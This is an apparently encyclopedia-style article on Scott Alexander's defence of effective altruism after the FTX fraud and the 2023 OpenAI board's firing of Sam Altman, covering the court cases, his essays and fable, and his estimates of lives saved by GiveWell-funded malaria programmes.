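# Scott Alexander's defence of effective altruism after FTX and the OpenAI board crisis

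## Effective altruism, FTX and the OpenAI board: what happened

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist and essayist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. He has written about effective altruism for more than a decade, runs a small grants programme, and considers himself an effective altruist. He defended the movement after two scandals about a year apart. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and a massive fraud came to light. Its founder was the movement's most famous donor. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job five days later. Two of the directors who voted him out had links to the movement. How well Alexander's defence holds up depends partly on the facts of the two cases, some of which came out in court only in 2026.

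### The movement and its money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and acts on them. Much of it draws on an older argument by the philosopher Peter Singer that someone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child has much the same reason to give money to save a child abroad from a cheaply preventable disease. The movement took shape around 2010, mostly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2007, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, started GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

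Global health is the cause that outsiders find easiest to accept. Donors pay for malaria bed nets or vitamin A supplements, and randomised trials give a fair idea of how many deaths these prevent. Animal welfare work goes mainly into campaigns against factory farming, such as pressing food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The third large cause is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Effective altruists worry most about advanced AI and engineered pandemics in this area. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, but anyone who expects the danger within a few decades can care about it without holding that view. Nobody can run a trial on preventing extinction, so the case for this spending relies more on argument and judgement than the case for bed nets does.

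Most of the large grants in all three areas came from Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned grantmaker of the period, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and until FTX the movement depended heavily on their fortune. Many smaller donors follow GiveWell's recommendations.

Some effective altruists also set out to make fortunes by "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. The argument for this depends on counterfactual impact, the difference someone makes compared with what would have happened without them. If a charity can fill a post anyway, a banker who funds three more posts may do more good than the person who takes the first one. MacAskill and 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, promoted the idea in the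 early 2010s and later gave it less weight.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried became the best-known person to follow that advice. As an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he met MacAskill, who made the case to him for earning to give. He worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in 2017 started Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had previously run the Centre. She and many of the staff left in early 2018, at least partly over concerns about his business ethics. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that people from this group had warned MacAskill and other movement leaders about him. Bankman-Fried opened FTX in 2019. At its peak, his fortune was worth more than $20 billion on paper, and he said he would give nearly all of it away.

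In February 2022 FTX's philanthropic arm launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects. Its stated aim was to spend at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. MacAskill served as an unpaid adviser. By September the fund had committed about $160 million, and this pace led people in the movement to think they could afford more ambitious projects.

The fraud was simple. An exchange holds its customers' dollars and coins and earns its income from trading fees. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports that Bankman-Fried promised customers their funds would be secure, then moved money to Alameda, which he also controlled, and used it for unauthorised purposes, including his own benefit. FTX's software made this easier by exempting Alameda from the rule that closed out other traders when their losses used up their collateral.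 On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, much of which was FTT, a token FTX had issued. The head of the rival exchange Binance announced that he would sell his FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX turned out to be about $8 billion short, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy.

The Future Fund's staff and MacAskill had resigned the day before. Charities that had hired people or signed leases because they had been promised grants would no longer receive the money. Alexander, who had helped the FTX Foundation look for good charities without pay, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that some recipients feared going into debt to return money they had already spent. Their fear was reasonable, because a bankruptcy estate can sue to recover payments the company made before it failed. Effective Ventures, the umbrella group that housed the Centre for Effective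 Altruism, later settled with the estate for about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, two weeks before the OpenAI firing, so the press covered the two stories together. In March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. He appealed, and on 12 June 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture. He had argued that the trial judge wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually be repaid in full. According to ABC News, the appeal judges answered that the government did not have to prove he meant anyone to lose money, because the fraud on customers was complete when he moved their money to Alameda,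 however firmly he believed he might return it.

Bankman-Fried wrote his own motion for a new trial and then asked in April 2026 to withdraw it, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*; the judge denied him a new trial. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that he applied for a presidential pardon in the week of the appeal ruling, but he has not received one so far. His remaining route is the Supreme Court, which he petitioned on 10 September 2026 to decide whether prosecutors may use evidence of customers' losses in a case like his, and whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine. The government's response was due on 16 November, and as of late October the court had set no date for deciding whether to hear the case.

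FTX's customers have been getting back more money than almost anyone expected in 2022. The Block's *FTX to distribute roughly $900 million to creditors* (2026) put the payout of March 2026 at $2.2 billion, and FTX (2026) announced a fifth payout, of about $900 million, for 31 July. That one brings customers of both the international and the American exchange to 105% of their allowed claims, and holders of the smallest claims to 120%. These percentages overstate what customers recovered because, as EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) explains, the bankruptcy process prices every claim in dollars as of 11 November 2022, near the bottom of the market, when Bitcoin stood at about $16,900. A customer who had one bitcoin on FTX therefore gets a little under $18,000 in cash for a coin that sold for over $120,000 in October 2025. The estate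 is also still disputing some claims, so the 105% rate doesn't mean every customer has been paid.

### The OpenAI board

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the company that built and sold ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, that artificial general intelligence (AI that can outdo people at most economically valuable work) should benefit all of humanity. Microsoft had invested billions and had no vote. Three directors had left earlier in 2023 without successors, which reduced the board to six people:

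| Director | Position in November 2023 | Link to EA | Vote on Altman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None | Took no part |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chair of the board | None | Took no part |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | None formal; co-led a team on controlling future AI | To remove |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | None formal | To remove |
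| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy | To remove |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | On the UK board of Effective Ventures | To remove |

OpenAI's board had ties to the movement before these two joined. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky, who by then ran Open Philanthropy, joined the board as part of the arrangement. He left in 2021, the year Toner joined.

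Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted without the other two directors and dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. OpenAI said it dismissed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chair, resigned the same day. The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, then replaced her over the weekend with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Over 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

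Employees had reasons to sign the letter other than trust in Altman's honesty. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a walkout would have stopped the sale. At least one signer had a reason closer to the board's concerns. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later told a jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to care about AI safety, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms.

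By the night of 21 November the two sides had a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when three more directors joined.

The fired directors said very little for months, while others offered explanations. Within days, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Shear contradicted that kind of account almost at once, writing that he had checked the board's reasoning before he took the job and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

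The law firm WilmerHale came to a similar conclusion after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The review is limited evidence on its own, because the new board commissioned it after Altman had returned to work and OpenAI never released the full report.

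In a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures on several occasions, and had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its competitor Anthropic. Her account is more consistent with the review than it may seem, because her complaint was that the directors could not believe what Altman told them, including about safety procedures.

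Far more came out through the lawsuit that Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, filed in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour around "honesty and candor" rather than any single act. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because the board was used to knowing little. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever had been thinking about his doubts for about a year, and he testified that he had gathered evidence of deception.

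Much of the documentation came from him and from Murati, according to Toner's testimony in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Murati complained that Altman kept "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). At first she privately supported the board's decision while staying in touch with Altman about his return. When he texted her during those days to ask how things were going, she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

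Altman disputes this account. He testified that the firing was an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had given him hardly any justification beyond a lack of candour, Quartz (2026) reported. The testimony against him also calls for some caution. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers made Altman's credibility their main target, and Murati and Sutskever had both founded competing AI companies by the time they testified. Still, Toner had told largely the same story two years earlier, and the complaints that started the process came from two senior executives who were not part of the effective altruism movement.

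So effective altruism seems to explain little of why the board wanted Altman gone. AI safety explains somewhat more, because it was why the directors thought his candour mattered so much. McCauley testified, according to the Piedmont Exedra, that she doubted whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever recalled in an October 2025 deposition that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Few corporate directors would say that, and her view may help explain why the board held out as long as it did. Toner and McCauley's votes also mattered. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, and without these two there would have been no majority.

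## The first response: the open thread and the parable of 2022

Alexander first responded to the FTX scandal in mid-November 2022, a few days after the bankruptcy filing. He put all his comments in the announcements at the top of Open Thread 250, one of his blog's weekly threads for open discussion, rather than in a regular post. He wrote that he wasn't sure why, except that if it wasn't a real post, perhaps the scandal wasn't real either.

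Some of the open thread is practical. FTX had funded good projects so quickly that other donors struggled to find any without funding, and now many of those projects were close to collapse for lack of a little money. Alexander asked anyone who could help to email him, and warned the charities that he expected to cover only a few percent of the shortfall. Most of the rest is argument, in response to people asking whether effective altruists approved of doing wrong to raise money, whether utilitarianism implied that Bankman-Fried should gamble without limit, and whether those who took his grants should have known better.

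### Doing wrong to fund good

Alexander answered that people in the movement had condemned this from the beginning. He quoted MacAskill, who wrote in 2017 that in "the vast majority of cases" it is a mistake to take up a career with seriously harmful direct effects, even if the benefits seem greater. He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had argued that because human brains are untrustworthy, people who start reasoning that the end justifies the means do awful things, so anyone who cares about consequences shouldn't reason that way.

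He himself contributed an ordering from his 2017 essay "Axiology, Morality, Law". Axiology, as he uses the word, concerns which outcomes are better for the world. Morality covers what people owe one another, and law covers what the state requires. He wrote that in a just society law outranks morality and morality outranks axiology, so people should do their legal duty, then their moral duty, and then try to improve the world if they have energy left over.

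Alexander put consequences last for reasons that are themselves about consequences. People in jail can't keep their obligations, outcasts can't improve much, and nobody can build anything good in a society where everyone expects to be cheated. This is rule utilitarianism, the view that one should follow the rules that have the best consequences when people generally follow them, instead of calculating case by case. Alexander pointed out that it has been part of every discussion of utilitarianism since John Stuart Mill. On this view, FTX's transfers to Alameda were wrong because they broke the law and a promise to customers, regardless of how many lives the money might have saved or whether Bankman-Fried meant to put it back.

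The qualifiers are the weak points. MacAskill wrote about most cases, and Alexander about just societies and "most normal situations". Alexander had even discussed whether one might break the rules if a single paper cut could end all disease. Someone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake may well decide that the situation isn't normal.

Effective altruists had this argument after the collapse. One held that classical utilitarianism, combined with longtermism and a belief that AI may end the world fairly soon, unavoidably leads to endorsing fraud to pay for AI safety. Another replied that higher stakes also make losing people's trust more harmful, so the case against fraud grows along with the case for it. The first answered that if the world may end in 20 or 30 years, a fraudster is less likely to get caught in time. A third was open to fraud if the victims were very rich and the chance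 of detection was around one in a million. So Alexander was right about what the movement's leading writers had published, but "pretty unanimous" slightly overstated the agreement.

Bankman-Fried seems to have known the rule-utilitarian answer and rejected it. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud, testified in October 2023 that he considered himself a utilitarian and thought that utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing didn't work. Her testimony clears people like MacAskill of having preached fraud, but it also suggests that their advice to follow such rules may not restrain someone who trusts his own calculations.

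One of Alexander's readers objected that he had answered too broad a question. Nearly everyone in the movement condemned criminal fraud, the reader said, but did they agree about marketing unhealthy food to children if somebody else would take the job anyway and the salary could go to charity? This is the usual reasoning behind earning to give. MacAskill's sentence excludes such a job only if its effects count as "seriously harmful".

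### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried had a reputation for being willing, in theory, to accept terrible bets. In March 2022 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that, with some caveats, he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything is left by then is about 1 in 840. People connected this with the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected prize that no sensible person would pay much to play.

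Alexander first replied that nobody should consider such bets unless they can follow the rules and avoid harming others, which gets harder as the sums grow. But he also thought that even an honest gambler with charitable money should take much less risk than such bets involve.

Alexander would have preferred that charities keep the FTX money they had rather than take a 50% chance of ten times as much and a 50% chance of nothing, partly because of diminishing returns. He granted that $20,000 buys twice as many bed nets as $10,000. But FTX mostly funded things like medical research, lobbying and AI research, where the best opportunities get funded first. In his example, the first dollar pays for an excellent lobbying group and the ten-billionth pays for an incompetent lobbyist.

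That preference is stronger than it looks, because the gamble offers five times as much money on average. Suppose the good done grows as money to the power *a*, so that *a* = 1 means every dollar does as much as the one before, and count the good done by the sure sum as 1. The gamble is then worth half of 10^*a*, which is below 1 only if ten times the money does less than twice the good. That requires *a* to be below about 0.30. Even if returns diminish so steeply that it takes four times the money to do twice the good (*a* = 0.5), the gamble still does more good on average.

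Alexander's other reason was that people who lose everything panic and grasp at unethical schemes, so the bad outcome is worse than zero. He admitted that he hadn't thought about it this way before FTX. This harm can be added to the formula. If ruin leads to harm *h*, on the same scale, then the gamble is worth half of 10^*a* minus half of *h*, and the sure sum is the better choice whenever *h* is greater than 10^*a* − 2.

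| Returns to money | Good done by ten times the money | Expected good of the gamble | Harm after ruin that makes the sure sum better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant (*a* = 1) | 10 | 5 | More than 8 |
| Square root (*a* = 0.5) | 3.16 | 1.58 | More than 1.16 |
| Break-even (*a* ≈ 0.30) | 2 | 1 | Any harm at all |
| Steeper (*a* = 0.25) | 1.78 | 0.89 | None needed |

So the argument depends heavily on the risk of desperate behaviour, unless returns fall off very steeply. They may not fall that steeply for long, because a movement with more money than it can spend on lobbying can buy bed nets instead. Alexander qualified his claim with "at least for the short term".

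The harm at FTX was large. Its $8 billion shortfall was about fifty times what the Future Fund had committed by September. But someone who believes that a well-donated dollar does a hundred times as much good as a dollar in a crypto trader's account could still calculate that the gamble was worth taking. This illustrates why Alexander wanted the rules to take priority over such calculations.

His account of temptation fits part of what happened. Alameda lost heavily in the crypto crash of 2022 and used customers' money to repay its lenders. But FTX had exempted Alameda from the usual limits in 2019, so desperation explains the size of the fraud better than how it became possible. Alexander didn't want to make too much of the philosophy, since hundreds of other crypto projects had turned out to be fraudulent without the St. Petersburg paradox playing any part. He expected ordinary human vices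 to explain at least as much.

### Who should have noticed

Alexander was most impatient with talk of red flags. Some of it came from outside critics, but more came from effective altruists who blamed themselves for missing things like an FTX employee who had once seemed to frown. He wrote that working out which financial companies are worse than everyone thinks is already called "finance", and that anyone better at it than the investors who trusted FTX should make $10 billion and give it to the victims.

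According to Alexander, a leading investigative newsroom had taken $5 million from Bankman-Fried, congressional Democrats had taken $40 million, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was about to make him the face of respectable crypto. Alexander saw no reason for an AI researcher who had googled FTX before accepting $5,000 to feel guilty for missing what they had all missed.

There is some evidence for this from before the collapse. Benjamin Todd, MacAskill's co-founder at 80,000 Hours, pointed out that in early 2022 the forecasters on Metaculus, a site where volunteers compete to predict events, gave about a 1% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year. There were only about forty of them, and they had no inside information, but they had every incentive to find a risk that others had overlooked.

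Some of the movement's leaders had more reason to distrust Bankman-Fried. Time named MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, among those who heard the warnings from Alameda's early staff in 2018 and 2019. Those staff hadn't foreseen a fraud on this scale either, so nobody can fairly say that the leaders knew about it. But the leaders had heard from his former colleagues that he was untrustworthy, which most investors and reporters hadn't. Alexander's defence works well for the researcher with the $5,000 grant, but he picked the easiest case, and the defence doesn't apply to the people who advised or ran the fund.

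Effective altruists also had plenty to worry about without suspecting a theft. One man controlled a large share of the movement's money and was becoming its public face. An effective altruist admitted having a sticker by the bed that read "What Would SBF Do?" Another attendee at a 2022 conference had made it. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster in the movement, had noted the risk to its reputation about six months before the collapse.

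Another member thought that hardly anyone had considered the question, and that this was a bigger mistake than a bad probability estimate. A sceptic replied that this was hindsight, and asked for a list of everything with a 1% chance of failing that would deserve somebody's full attention. That answers the demand for investigators well, but some precautions don't depend on guessing which donor is the crook. The movement could have taken Bankman-Fried's money without celebrating him, or asked him to hand it to an independent body before anyone promised grants from it.

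Alexander was harder on himself than on the grantees. He said he had never taken money from FTX as an organisation, but disclosed that Bankman-Fried and a few employees had bought subscriptions to his blog in January 2021 at far above the normal price. He said he would put that money towards rescuing charities. He had never met Bankman-Fried, but around 2018 he had been friendly with another senior person at the companies. He was devastated because he had trusted and looked up to these people. He wrote that he hadn't told anyone else to trust FTX but would have if they had asked, and that readers should "lower your opinion of me accordingly".

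He had come closer to telling them than this suggests. In *Open Thread 214* (2022), published on 7 March, he announced the Future Fund as "run by various great people who I trust" and encouraged readers with suitable projects to apply. He was vouching for the staff, not the exchange, so the two statements don't strictly conflict. But a reader who took a grant on his word was relying on FTX's money. Alexander did not mention the announcement in his disclosures.

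He also wrote a satire, "If The Media Reported On Other Things Like It Does Effective Altruism". In one mock news item, a gunman wounds a leading UN climatologist, and the reporter asks why anyone should trust a man who claims to predict the temperature until 2200 but couldn't predict a mass shooting in his own neighbourhood. Effective altruists quoted it against Cowen, who had written that hardly anyone at the Future Fund saw the "existential risk" to the fund itself, and that he therefore doubted their ability to predict existential risk in general.

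One reader thought the analogy failed because a climatologist claims to understand only the climate, while the fund's staff claimed some skill with catastrophic risks of all kinds. A closer match would be a climate institute that builds its headquarters on a flood plain and doesn't buy insurance. The objection is partly right. The staff's failure to spot the trouble at FTX is a reason to trust their general judgement somewhat less, but it is weak evidence about whether their specific arguments on pandemics or AI are correct.

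### "The Prophet and Caesar's Wife"

Alexander's fable "The Prophet and Caesar's Wife" probably predates the scandal, although it looks like another response to it. Play Podcasts' list for the *Astral Codex Ten Podcast*, which features readings of his posts, has no episode of the fable from 6 November 2022 to mid-February 2023. This is weak evidence, and one episode from around early December is missing from the list. The comments on the fable are better evidence. Several readers connected it with effective altruism without mentioning FTX or Bankman-Fried, which would have been strange after 11 November. One of them mentioned Alexander's review of *What We Owe the Future*, which MacAskill published in August 2022. The fable therefore most likely dates from between late August and early November.

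If so, the fable can't be about Wytham Abbey either. Oxford Clarion's *The life and death of Oxford’s ‘effective altruism’ dream* describes the abbey as a fifteenth-century manor house outside Oxford that belonged to an effective altruist charity and later went on sale for £15 million. In December 2022, critics mocked the movement for buying a country house to hold events in. Nothing connects the fable to that row, although its bishops in golden palaces seem to fit. Neither FTX nor effective altruism appears by name in the text.

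The title comes from the saying that Caesar's wife must be above suspicion. A wandering Prophet finds the Bishop of Cragmacnois, a poor town, living in a golden palace. The Bishop reasonably replies that his brother the Prince lends him the palace, that it costs the Church nothing, and that nobody could turn it into help for the poor. The Prophet tells him to move to a hovel anyway, because a good reputation is worth more than any treasure. In rich Belazzia, the Prophet finds another Bishop living in a hovel and wearing a hair shirt, and tells him to get a palace because the locals despise his poverty.

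The bishops follow this advice in different ways. The Bishop of Zhodovsk, another poor town, builds a fake hovel with a palace hidden beneath it, at perhaps ten times the price of an ordinary palace. The Prophet tells him he is doing the best he can, "conditional on being a bad person". The Bishop of Belazzia moves into a palace but sleeps in a hovel in the basement, and lines his silk robe with hair so that he won't get soft. A third bishop, in a diocese of bog people, copies the luxury of Belazzia and says the Prophet should have preached a simple rule against luxury for everyone.

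The bishops of Zhodovsk and Belazzia then exchange dioceses, so that the one who loves luxury can live in the rich town and the one who prefers hardship can live in the poor one. The Prophet still finds fault. The bishop who loves luxury serves the wines he likes instead of the ones his guests prefer. The bishop who prefers hardship works the soil all day, but his skin never tans or hardens, so the Prophet gives him a magic stone to roughen it. The Prophet says that using the stone isn't dishonest, because it makes people believe something true.

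Both bishops die. The people of Zhodovsk find the stone, conclude that their hermit was secretly an aristocrat, and give up on the Church. In Belazzia, people find the hair-lined shirts and basement hovel that the hermit had left behind, and they raise money for a cathedral in honour of the man who had enjoyed the palace.

Meanwhile Caesar's actual wife has asked the Prophet for help. She once slept with the Grand Vizier, and his servant is blackmailing her into sleeping with him too. The Prophet reasons that a scandal could start a civil war and kill thousands, so she should do it. She becomes pregnant while Caesar is away at war. "I forgot that could happen," says the Prophet, and Caesar cuts his throat. In Heaven, God assures him that all the suffering in the world is for the greater good. The Prophet says he doesn't doubt it, but it's terrible PR, and he has some suggestions.

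One reader took the Church to stand for effective altruism, its bishops for the members, and the Prophet for the critics, who demand one thing and then its opposite. She compared the Prophet with the opponents of Christianity described by G. K. Chesterton, who thought any stick was good enough to beat Christianity with. This reading explains why no bishop can satisfy the Prophet. It fits the opening less well, because there he gives both bishops, Cragmacnois and Belazzia, the same advice, which is to live in whatever way will impress the people around them.

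Other readers saw the parable as an attack on managing appearances by calculating consequences, and I think the plot favours them. God tells the Prophet that he has spent his life trying to serve the Church and has brought thousands to the faith, so he isn't its enemy. His advice fails because he keeps working out what people will believe and overlooks simple possibilities, such as people searching a dead man's belongings. By the time he reaches Caesar's wife, he has given up on her being pure and only wants her to look pure.

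One reader thought this made the Prophet a good metaphor for effective altruism. That goes further than the story does, since the Prophet calculates only how things will look, not how much good they will do. But in both the fable and Open Thread 250, people get into trouble by working out a clever exception for each case when a plain rule would have served them better.

Bankman-Fried turned out to be quite like the Bishop of Zhodovsk. He drove a Toyota Corolla in the Bahamas while living in a luxury penthouse, and Ellison testified that he chose the modest car because it was better for his image.

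## The defence of November 2023: lives saved against two scandals

About a week after Altman returned to OpenAI, Alexander published a much bolder defence of the movement, *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, on Astral Codex Ten. It opens by noting that socialists were calling effective altruists hypercapitalists while Silicon Valley was calling them communist bureaucrats. According to Alexander, the critics agreed only that the movement had endorsed Bankman-Fried and bungled the removal of Altman.

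Alexander thought it was predictable that outsiders would hear about effective altruism mainly when it fails. Effective altruists look for problems that most people ignore, so most people don't notice when the work goes well. The news covers a billionaire's arrest, but not a child in Congo who doesn't catch malaria. Outsiders therefore conclude that the movement mostly fails.

This could explain the bad reputation of a good movement or a mediocre one equally well, so Alexander spends most of the post listing what he thought people had missed.

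### What he counted

He counted something as an achievement if effective altruists had either paid for it or done the work. He also admitted to "slightly conflating" the movement with rationalism (the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason) and with people who worry about AI. The AI entries need separate treatment. Besides the lives saved, the main health and animal entries were these:

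| Entry | How he reached the number | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 million treatments for parasitic worms | $50 million in grants, halved for overhead, at $1 a child | Researchers disagree about how much deworming helps |
| Clean water for 5 million people | A grant to extend a programme from 4 million people to 9.5 million | This was the grant's target, not a count of people reached |
| 400 million hens out of cages | Half of an estimated 800 million | The half is his guess at the movement's share |
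| 500,000 pigs out of tiny crates | A compromise between estimates from 300,000 to 700,000 | Credits the movement with all of a Californian ballot measure that it helped fund |

Alexander showed his calculations in footnotes and often rounded in the direction that weakened his case. But his rule measures involvement rather than counterfactual impact, so when several funders share a project, each could claim full credit for it.

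### Two hundred thousand lives

The entry he relied on most was "about 200,000 lives", mostly saved from malaria. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys insecticide-treated bed nets, claimed to have prevented 185,000 deaths. Alexander counted it as mainly an effective altruist project because about $90 million of its roughly $100 million a year came through GiveWell. He also counted Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive medicine. The movement had given it about $100 million a year for "several years", enough to save 20,000 lives a year at GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per death prevented. Adding one year of this would bring the total to 205,000, and adding three would bring it to 245,000, so he rounded down.

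He also compared the total with malaria deaths worldwide, which he said had fallen from about 1,000,000 in 2000 to 600,000 in 2015, mostly because of nets. By that measure, the movement's best year accounted for about a tenth of the fall. A better comparison is with the number of deaths prevented. The Malaria Atlas Project's *The changing impact of malaria control in Africa 2000-2025* (2025) estimates that nets and other measures against mosquitoes prevented 3.5 million deaths between 2000 and 2024. AMF's 185,000 would be about 5% of that, which seems plausible for a charity of its size.

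These totals come from models, though. A sceptical review, *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading*, pointed out that GiveWell itself had once looked at Africa-wide data and found no convincing link between more malaria control and fewer malaria deaths. The case for nets rests mainly on randomised trials.

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) accounts for the possibility that other funders would have paid for the nets anyway. It puts the chance that they would replace GiveWell's money at 20% to 60%, depending on the country, and cuts its estimates of the good done by 15% to 40%. In Uganda, this adjustment raises the cost of preventing a death from about $3,400 to about $5,000. A critic who takes $5,000 a life and then subtracts something for other donors is therefore making the same adjustment twice.

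The Against Malaria Foundation's figure of 185,000 deaths prevented is harder to assess. Its Canadian branch uses GiveWell's cost models to calculate how many deaths it has prevented, at about $5,000 per death. If the parent charity did the same in 2023, its figure already allows for other donors too. But in that case Alexander was wrong to treat GiveWell's evaluation as support for the charity's number, since both would come from the same model.

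Outside modellers have estimated a similar cost per death prevented. CHAI's *379 million cases averted* (2026) describes work by Imperial College London and the Malaria Atlas Project, who estimated that the American government's malaria programme costs $6,205 per death prevented. At that cost, the money behind Alexander's estimate of 200,000 lives saved would have saved about 160,000.

GiveWell has also started checking the results of past grants. In 2023 its researchers conceded that they had done little of this. In an April 2026 podcast, GiveWell staff described a review of past AMF grants in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where provinces receive their nets at different times. They compared children by how long they had been protected and found that net campaigns cut the risk of death by around a quarter. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* gives a smaller published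 estimate of 16% lower mortality among children born in the year after a campaign, with a margin of error that includes no effect. The evidence was stronger when the researchers combined all children born after campaigns. The 16% estimate is about what GiveWell's model predicts.

They know less about other donors. In the podcast they said they used to assume that campaigns in Congo would still go ahead without them, only later, but no longer think so. They also commissioned an outside report on whether anyone else would fill the gaps. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that 46 million of the 92 million nets funded by the August 2026 grant to AMF would not otherwise reach anyone, and that the grant will prevent about 67,000 deaths.

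GiveWell's totals have since passed Alexander's. GiveWell (2021), on a page updated in November 2025, expects the $1.45 billion it directed to its top charities from 2009 to 2024 to save about 340,000 lives. That includes vitamin A and vaccination programmes, which Alexander left out of his sum. For malaria alone, GiveWell says "over 200,000" lives from more than $1 billion, a figure that includes money given after he wrote. For its grants from 2022 to 2024, GiveWell estimates an average cost per life saved of about $5,500 through AMF and $4,000 through Malaria Consortium. Alexander's estimate was probably a little high for malaria and about right overall. The word "saved" was slightly premature, because charities count nets they have paid for but not yet handed out.

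Moskovitz and Tuna would presumably have given their fortune to something even if effective altruism had never existed. But few of the things rich people usually fund save a life for $5,000, so allowing for this probably reduces the total only modestly.

### Guns, melanoma, AIDS and 9/11

Alexander knew that 200,000 lives saved abroad would not move many readers, so he restated the number in terms of American causes. After first claiming that effective altruists had recently ended all gun violence in the United States, cured melanoma and AIDS, and prevented an attack on the scale of 9/11, he admitted that they had done none of these things but said they had saved as many people as if they had.

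Alexander put yearly deaths at 20,000 from gun violence, 8,000 from melanoma and 13,000 from AIDS, and added the 3,000 victims of 9/11, for a total of 44,000. He compared this with about 50,000 lives saved a year, which he calculated by dividing the money GiveWell had moved in the previous year by its cost per life saved. At $5,000 a life, that implies GiveWell moved about $250 million.

The American numbers are rough. The gun figure leaves out suicides, which would more than double it. The AIDS figure looks too high, since death certificates list HIV as the cause of about 5,000 American deaths a year. Ending gun violence would also spare many people injury and fear, which a count of deaths doesn't measure. But most people who die of malaria are small children, who lose far more years of life than the typical melanoma patient.

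GiveWell's later estimates support the yearly figure. GiveWell expected its 2024 grants to save 74,000 lives, and its *Metrics Report 2025* gives about 86,000 for the year to January 2026, during which it directed $427 million.

### The sentence he took back

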